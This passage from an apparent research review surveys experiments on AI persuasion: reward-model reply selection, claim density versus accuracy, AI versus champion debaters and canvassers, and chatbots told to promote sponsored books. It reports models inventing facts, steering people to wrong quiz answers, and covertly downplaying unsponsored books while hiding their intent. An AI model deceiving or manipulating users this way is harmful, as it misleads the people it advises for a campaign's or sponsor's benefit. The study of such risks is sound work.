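| Post-training | March 2025 version of GPT-4o against August 2024 version | 3.5 |

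The estimate for size assumes that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. It is most reliable for the open models, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained them all for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and mostly secret methods, size made no clear difference. Grok 3 probably used about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, yet it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

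The newer GPT-4o shows how much post-training can matter. It was thought to be the same size as the older version, yet the difference in persuasiveness between the two was larger than the predicted gain from a model a hundred times bigger than the current leading models.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried imitation for their own post-training, training Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. El and Zou had similarly trained their models on winning sales pitches. The gain for the Llama models was too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because a conversation can look persuasive when the person was simply easy to persuade, and a model learns little from copying the chatbot's side of such a conversation.

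The reward model worked better. It was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model, which was not itself changed, wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The participant saw only the reply that the reward model scored highest.

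A simple calculation shows what such a method depends on. Suppose the replies' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and its correlation with the reward model's scores is *r*. The chosen reply will then beat an average one by about:

- 1.63 × *r* × *s* with 12 candidates
- 1.87 × *r* × *s* with 20 candidates

Adding eight more candidates increases the gain by only 15%. If the replies are all alike, *s* is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can't help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is why the gains were smaller with commercial models, which may write more consistent replies.

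Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that the method raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, or slightly more. The largest gain from post-training given in their abstract, 51%, appears to refer to this model. A campaign would therefore not need a leading company's model, or its permission, to get a persuasive chatbot.

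The reward model stands in for people, as El and Zou's simulated shoppers do. But it was trained on the reactions of real people, and Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the result on real people. The gain with Llama is good evidence that selecting messages with an artificial judge can work when the judge is trained on enough human data.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the prompt, comparing a basic instruction to be persuasive with seven alternatives, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. The instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic prompt, a 27% improvement. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. They may still work well between people, who may respond differently to a sympathetic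 listener when they know it is a machine.

### The dispute over personalisation

Personalisation, or microtargeting, means fitting a message to what the persuader knows about the target. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) argues that it is worrying because most scholars accept that it works, and language models could remove the cost of profiling people and writing a different message for each of them.

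Experiments with language models have mostly found little benefit from tailoring political messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 was given information about each reader, and its messages were persuasive but not significantly more so than untargeted ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one.

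The British experiments were large enough to detect a small benefit from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including adding a participant's opinion to the prompt and training the reward model on details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 points on a base of 8.5, about 5%, and no method gained more than one point. A smaller study could easily miss an effect of that size, so this finding is compatible with the earlier null results. The results differ more clearly on interaction, which helped considerably in Britain.

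Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves half the population by 12 points and the other half by 4, and a second argument does the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument moves them by 8 points on average, while matching each person to the right one moves them by 12. If both arguments move everybody by about 8 points, matching adds nothing. The small gain in Britain suggests that people are closer to this second case, at least for the kind of arguments these models write.

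Even a chatbot with no profile of its target can respond to what the person types, so the British tests measured what extra information adds to an ordinary conversation. In the American election experiment, chatbots that responded more closely to a person's own arguments persuaded more, but this was a correlation. Lin and colleagues tested the idea in Poland by telling some chatbots to use only arguments that would appeal to voters in general, and found no significant loss of persuasiveness. That test was probably imprecise, since a related comparison in the same experiment had a margin of error of about 4.5 points, enough to hide a useful benefit.

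### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in one conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

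The figure of 0.30 points per claim fits some of the results better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all the methods for increasing persuasion by selecting the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.9 extra claims would add about 5.1 points, most of the 6.5-point gain.

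The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which accounts for about 0.35 points of their 2.3-point gain, so it must mostly have picked replies that were better in some other way. Even for the prompts, the evidence is inconclusive, because there were only eight of them, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone or structure of a chatbot's replies.

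To measure accuracy, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each from 0 to 100. Of these claims, 81% scored above 50, which Hackenburg and colleagues count as accurate. The automatic scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, with a correlation of 0.84. However, the researchers chose those messages to cover the whole range from false to true, so the agreement would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, where most claims are accurate.

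| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama trained to imitate | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Largest Llama told to invent information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The fact-based prompt also cut the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% in GPT-4.5 in one experiment (82% to 72% in another). In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, or nearly seven per conversation, compared with an average of 16%, or about one per conversation.

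The fact-based prompt also increased the number of accurate claims participants heard. With it, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, about 16 of them accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten, of which fewer than eight were accurate. The model probably has limited solid evidence on each issue and adds less reliable claims when prompted for more.

If so, the false claims are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. After they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

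Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared when developers or researchers changed how a model of a given size argued. A company could probably reduce the trade-off by checking claims before the chatbot sends them, though this would slow its replies and might make them less persuasive. Neither study tested such checks.

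Twenty-five claims in nine minutes is about one every 22 seconds. Few people could examine claims at that rate, so this may not be rational persuasion even if the claims are factual. Rand adds, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", which a fact-checker who scores claims one at a time would miss.

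### Paid participants and stated preferences

Referees of the *Nature* paper doubted that the effects would carry over to a real campaign, because people who join survey panels and agree to talk with an AI may be unusually open to it and expect to complete a task. Lin and colleagues agreed, and wrote that getting voters to talk with a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, especially the opposition supporters who responded most. Their data gave some reason for caution, since the effects were smaller among politically involved people and among those who trusted AI less, though still significant in both groups.

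Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could leave after two turns and still collect their fixed fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns. That suggests interest, but only among people who had already signed up for a paid survey. The researchers share Simon's concern about attention, because most people may avoid long, fact-filled conversations outside a study.

It is less clear what participants thought the chatbot was for. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But in the peer review file, Lin and colleagues say the instructions gave the purpose as seeing how humans and AI interact, and described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental". People who believed this may have been less guarded than with a chatbot that carried a campaign's name. Lin and colleagues cite other work in which labelling a persuader as human or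 AI made no difference, but that doesn't show what happens when the label names a political party.

The experiments also measured stated preferences rather than actual votes. Someone who moves from 100 to 98 on a preference scale will almost certainly vote as before, so one referee asked how many people had changed sides. Responses to the question about vote choice give a partial answer. They shifted by about two points in the United States and far more in Canada and Poland. For ethical reasons, Lin and colleagues told participants the experiment's purpose before election day so that it would not affect the real result, which meant they could not measure its effect on real votes.

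One referee complained that the paper reported dozens of statistical tests without correcting for their number, which makes false positives more likely. Lin and colleagues replied that they had registered their main outcomes in advance, but later added corrected figures. The main American effects on vote choice remained significant.

Another referee questioned the paper's gloomy tone. The referee argued that the chatbots were polite and mostly accurate, unlike much political talk on television or social media, and might help inattentive voters learn something. Lin and colleagues removed the phrase "grave threat to democracy" and wrote instead of an "important role" in future elections.

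### Newer models against a real advert

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026), a Yale University study, compared newer models with a campaign advert in the same experiment. The researchers recruited 12,988 people in August 2025. For immigration, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The table shows the increase in the share of people who sided with the persuader.

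| Persuader | Lower tuition for immigrants | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 points | 14.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 points | 11.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 points | 12.7 points |
| Campaign advert | 13.5 points | 5.9 points (estimated) |

The comparison is sound for immigration. For the minimum wage, a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers used an earlier study's result, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment lowered the advert's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, but even the higher figure is below every chatbot's. The earlier study had used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that newer models have become more persuasive than adverts. None of the four models ever refused to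 argue its assigned side.

However, people spent more time with the chatbots than with the advert. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, which take about two and a half minutes to read, not counting the time participants spent writing. The advert persuaded more people per minute of attention. A campaign can also show an advert to voters who would never choose to start a conversation about tuition fees.

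A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The Yale results also suggest that telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le compared a plain request to persuade with the fact-based prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues, which had made the models of early 2025 more persuasive. Averaged over the four models in the first experiment, the fact-based prompt made no clear difference. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. From both experiments together, the researchers conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and substantially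 hurts GPT. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked, so demanding more could make their messages harder to follow.

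## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A chatbot that beats an advert may still argue worse than a skilled person, because an advert cannot answer objections. Until 2025, most direct comparisons found language models and people about equally persuasive. An early one, Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), used 56 claims on which few people have firm views, such as that governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it of about 250 words, written by either a person or a model. The human arguments moved readers slightly further than those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

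The human writers were ordinary participants competing for a bonus, not professionals. But the model's score was an average over four prompts. The prompt that let the model make up facts and sources persuaded readers more than the other three, so an unscrupulous campaign would use only that one.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.02. On a 100-point scale where individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point in the models' favour.

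The results behind the average varied widely, and chance explains only about a quarter of that variation. Five of the 12 comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family, and in seven the reader saw a single message and could not reply. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, the models did much better compared with humans in conversations than in single messages. But 12 comparisons are too few for such an analysis, as they warn, and it also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

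*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, one of the seven studies, had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of the cases that were not ties, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*.

### A quiz with money on both sides

People may not try very hard to persuade others if they earn nothing by it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid both the human persuaders and the quiz takers. The 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders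 earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it about twice as much when arguing for wrong ones (15.1 percentage points against 7.8). A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. It was about as persuasive as they were overall, but better at steering people to wrong answers.

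On the first quiz question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, but the gap narrowed by roughly one point per question. After quiz takers resisted a wrong answer from Claude, staying at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop when the persuader was human. A model that repeatedly misleads the same customers or voters may therefore lose much of its advantage, an effect that experiments with a single conversation cannot detect.

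Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. But in an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success was more clearly linked to its use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" than to the length of its messages.

### Stronger opponents

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, recruited far better human persuaders. The researchers were mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They released the paper in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in November. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured opinions and the fourth measured charitable donations.

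In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then chatted by text in real time with either an AI or a person, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six were instructed to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in Britain in 2025.

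The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a representative sample of British survey participants. The second was the best performers in a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

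| Human persuaders | Preparation | Hourly pay | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 tournament conversations | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

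The AI models moved people by about 12.9 points, nearly three times as far as the laypeople did and about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. The debaters had voted on which policies to argue for, and the other groups had to use the same ones, so any advantage from the choice of topics would have gone to the debaters.

Money is unlikely to explain the gap. The best laypeople earned an extra £10, while each of the other groups had prizes of up to £1,000 for its best persuaders. Tournament winners and debaters also received a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone who moved opinions two-thirds as far as the AI would earn £10. The debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation.

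An average could hide a few people who were as good as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI models' average in those experiments. But most persuaders held only 8 to 25 conversations, so the statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which makes outliers less likely to appear. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, though if all 318 had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have done so by chance. A few people may still match the AI, but these data don't show anyone clearly beating it.

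The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy and slightly larger among those who knew less about it.

### Coaching from the winner

Strong chess and Go programs have taught human players new ideas, and persuaders might likewise learn from a more persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, check how far each had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

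The debaters applied some of the coaching. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their effect on opinions rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, compared with its 6.0-point lead over the uncoached debaters within their own experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that averages the AI's performance over three experiments.) However, the coaching lasted only eight hours, and the debaters had years of habits from competitions in which they address judges, not someone who disagrees with them.

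### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, a champion debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this difference in speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that sent replies of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word count, and some always wrote too much or too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

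ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the fraction of the data already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, so that later short messages offset the earlier long ones.

When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's messages, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Message for message, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion. Its advantage in the other conversations came from how much it could write in the time available. The test does not show whether length or speed mattered more, because both were limited at once.

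To keep AI-generated text out of the human side, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. A debater with eight hours of research therefore had to retype every fact. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste prepared answers, as a campaign worker might. The AI's lead of four to six points over the experts would probably shrink in those settings, though nobody has measured by how much.

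### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount the AI says matters because saying more conveys more information. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. When it was slowed, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell only about half as much. People also found the slowed AI more human-like, but this evidently did not make up for the lost content.

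Across the groups of human persuaders and the versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89). This fits the link between claims and persuasion found in the British experiments in 2025. However, an R² calculated from group averages is usually much higher than one calculated from individual conversations, and this one rests on few data points. The researchers report the same R² for the human persuaders alone, but the experiments they analysed included only four groups of them.

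The slowed AI fits this explanation less well. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, an increase of 1.6, so they must have gone from about three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Between the fast and slow AI, each doubling of the number of claims went with a gain of about 2.6 points. At that rate, the coached debaters should have been some 3.5 points behind the slowed AI. Either each of their claims persuaded more, or long, fast replies have some benefit unrelated to facts, perhaps because detail suggests effort or expertise. Hackenburg and colleagues' own analysis gives weak evidence of the same gap. When it includes the slowed AI, people are 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI for the same number of claims, but this difference could be chance.

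Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A persuader with enough true things to write therefore gains nothing by lying, though carelessness doesn't make it less persuasive either, at least in a 15-minute conversation with someone who can't easily check. This may also explain why permission to invent facts helped in Anthropic's 2024 test, since a model that can make up evidence never runs out of it.

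### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a company whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, an approach that had worked well in earlier research on political action.

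People who talked with Claude gave an average of 21.3 pence more than a control group that discussed a neutral topic, while people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The June version of the paper put these effects at 17.2 and 6.4 pence, so the size of Claude's lead depends somewhat on the analysis, but Claude was well ahead in both. According to the June version, Claude did better partly because more people gave and partly because donors gave larger amounts.

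Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven ways in which a conversation might encourage giving. These included stirring emotions and helping people form a specific plan to donate, neither of which was in its instructions. Some of this may be a halo effect, in which people who enjoyed a conversation rate everything about it more highly.

Claude won when raising real donations, but the sums were tiny. Donors recruited for the charity by the canvassers' firm gave an average of about £36.50, presumably from their own money rather than from a bonus they had just received. For this reason, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, considers the paper's headline about donations substantially overstated. Giving away 30 pence of a windfall costs almost nothing, so a pleasant and informative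 conversation may be enough to persuade someone to do it. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment is much harder, and a canvasser's experience might matter more there.

### After five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the canvassers' opinion experiment. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

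The debaters' effect may have faded no faster than the AI's. If it had also shrunk to 15% of its original size, it would have fallen from 8.3 points to about 1.2, which might be too little for the survey to detect.

Most of the fading probably happens early. In the 2025 British experiments, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect was left after one month. At that rate, about 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. The 15% left after ten months suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest, although the two sets of experiments used different models and topics. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, and people who answer a survey ten months later may not be typical of all participants.

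When participants from the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked with Claude did not donate detectably more than the control group.

How much this decay matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days. A charity that wants loyal supporters, or a movement that wants to change public opinion, would have to repeat the conversation. Nobody has tested whether repetition adds to the effect or whether people grow wary, as Claude's quiz takers did.

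### Which experts, and at what

The debaters and canvassers were experts in persuasion, but probably few were experts in persuading strangers by typing. Debaters train to speak in front of judges, and most of the canvassers' 10,000 conversations were presumably spoken. Speech would remove much of the AI's speed advantage, because listeners can take in only so many words a minute. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing, so a face and a voice may add little.

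Much of a canvasser's skill also lies in getting a passer-by to stop or a householder to keep the door open. Participants in the experiment were paid about £12 an hour, so neither the canvassers nor the AI had to win their attention in this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that AI's superiority in such studies has not carried over outside them.

Linch puts current AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional, well below where these experiments would place it. The estimates differ partly because Linch counts building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing new ideologies as persuasion, and none of these can be done in 14 minutes of text. Linch also relies on how little influence AI appears to have had so far, which may be due as much to limited opportunity as to limited ability.

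The experiments also left out established trust, because every human persuader was an anonymous stranger. In ordinary life, many of the people who change our minds are friends, doctors or colleagues with a record we can judge. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows.

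## Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

Customers come to a shopping assistant for advice, but if its owner also takes money from sellers, the advice may serve the sellers instead. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that telling a chatbot to promote certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose them, and that most people did not notice the promotion. The experiment shows what a shopping assistant could do for a sponsor, but the adverts that companies sell in chatbots in late 2026 work differently.

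### Choosing a book

In a study run in January and February 2026, each of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books picked one to receive afterward. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Of the books it displayed, the software secretly marked one in five as sponsored, chosen at random. The sponsored books were therefore on average as good and as relevant as the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

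Some participants used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time, two of them sponsored. The others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored.

| Version | How it promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of each page | 22.4% |
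| Chat, placement only | Displayed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | Displayed them first, and the model tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | Same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Same as persuasion, but the model also had instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

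Salvi and colleagues emphasise that people chose sponsored books at nearly three times the rate with the persuasive chat as with search. The chat with placement only is a better comparison, because it differs from the persuasive chat only in the model's instructions. Those instructions raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points. About 73% of people in the placement version chose an unsponsored book, so persuasion changed the choices of nearly half of the people who would otherwise have done so, assuming it put nobody off the sponsored books.

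The search page is also a weak benchmark for ordinary advertising. Its rate of 22.4% is not significantly above the 20% expected by chance, so placing products at the top of the page had almost no effect. Real search adverts probably work better, because advertisers target people who are likely to want the product.

The results did not differ significantly between the five models. But only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the experiment could have detected only large differences.

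### How the models sold a book

To find out how the models persuaded people, two researchers read a sample of conversations and identified 11 techniques, six that promote a book and five that downplay one. Three newer models then coded all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion versions, and a technique counted only if all three found it. Their coding agreed closely with the researchers' coding.

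The table shows how much more often the models used a technique on one kind of book than on the other, in the version with open persuasion and no labels.

| Technique | What the model wrote | Gap in use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points more for sponsored books |
| Personalisation | Links to the reader's stated tastes | 65 points more for sponsored books |
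| Embellishment | Plausible praise that the catalogue could not confirm | 43 points more for sponsored books |
| Social proof | Popularity as a reason to read the book | 33 points more for sponsored books |
| Hard fabrication | Claims that the catalogue showed to be false | 3 points more for sponsored books |
| Active hedging | Caveats and warnings | 55 points more for unsponsored books |
| Understated description | A flat line or two with no reason to read the book | 42 points more for unsponsored books |

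The other four techniques were presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality, comparing a book unfavourably with another on the list, making unverifiable claims that readers disliked the first book, and criticising it with provably false statements.

Outright lies were rare. In an invented example, a model might call the sponsored thriller "perfect for someone who loved your last two picks" and its rival "a bit slow in places". Both remarks could be fair, and a fact-checker who scored each sentence separately would find little wrong. But the model warns about the rival because nobody paid to promote it.

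Active hedging was the technique most closely associated with users choosing a sponsored book. Other things equal, a conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the model hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it hedged equally about both. The figure was 19 points for understated descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuade more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book.

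That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. The models chose their own techniques, so they may have written differently to readers who already liked the sponsored book. They also praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, so there were too few conversations without praise to measure its effect.

When told to hide their intent, the models treated the books more evenly. The gap in personalisation fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in understated descriptions from 42 to 8. Descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than the others, down from 67. The models' gain over placement alone also fell, from 34.4 points to 13.8. Salvi and colleagues write that even hidden persuasion doubled the rate of the two placement versions, but its rate of 40.7% is 1.8 times the rate for search and only 1.5 times the rate for chat with placement. A dishonest shop would face a trade-off,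 because the techniques that sell most are also easier to notice. But even a gain of 13.8 points would be worth a lot of money to a seller.

### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who answered yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Participants who answered no scored zero.

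| Version | Reported bias | Correct books, among those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The detection score is roughly the product of the other two columns, so for open persuasion it is 0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%. It is low because few people noticed anything, though those who did usually knew which books the model was promoting.

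About 11% of people also reported bias in the two placement versions, and in the search version they were barely better than chance at identifying the sponsored books. Some people evidently suspect bias whatever they see. The 14.6% for hidden persuasion is not significantly higher than this 11% background rate.

Everyone in the disclosure group received a warning and saw the labels, yet only 39.9% reported any bias or promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Participants may also have thought the question was about unfair or secret promotion and answered no because this promotion was open. In that case, the score of 35.1% understates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

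### How much the labels helped

With the warning and labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have done nothing or may have removed a substantial part of the effect. Salvi and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. They also ran the version with labels as a separate study, about two weeks after the version without them, so the two groups may have differed slightly.

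Labels did not solve the problem, because even a 15-point fall would leave the sponsored share at 46%, far above the 26.8% for placement alone. The models also sometimes undermined the labels by presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality.

A sponsorship label may fail because it warns shoppers to be careful but doesn't help them choose an alternative. Someone who distrusts the chatbot's praise for one thriller can still judge the other four only by the chatbot's descriptions.

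### A dollar or the book

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had picked by letting each participant keep the book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models created "genuine conviction", since people who had only gone along with the chatbot should have been quick to take the cash.

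The test is too coarse to support much of that. About two-thirds of the participants preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot study almost everyone gave up the book for $2. Most people apparently cared little about the book they had chosen, whichever version they used. The test would also miss any loss of value that didn't take a book from above $1 to below it. Someone persuaded to pick a book worth $2 to them instead of one worth $4 would still keep it over the dollar.

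The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same exchange again. With open persuasion, the share who kept the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. About one in six of those who had kept it (26 of roughly 152) now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. The share fell by 3.2 points with placement alone in the chat and by 1.2 points with search, which was not statistically significant.

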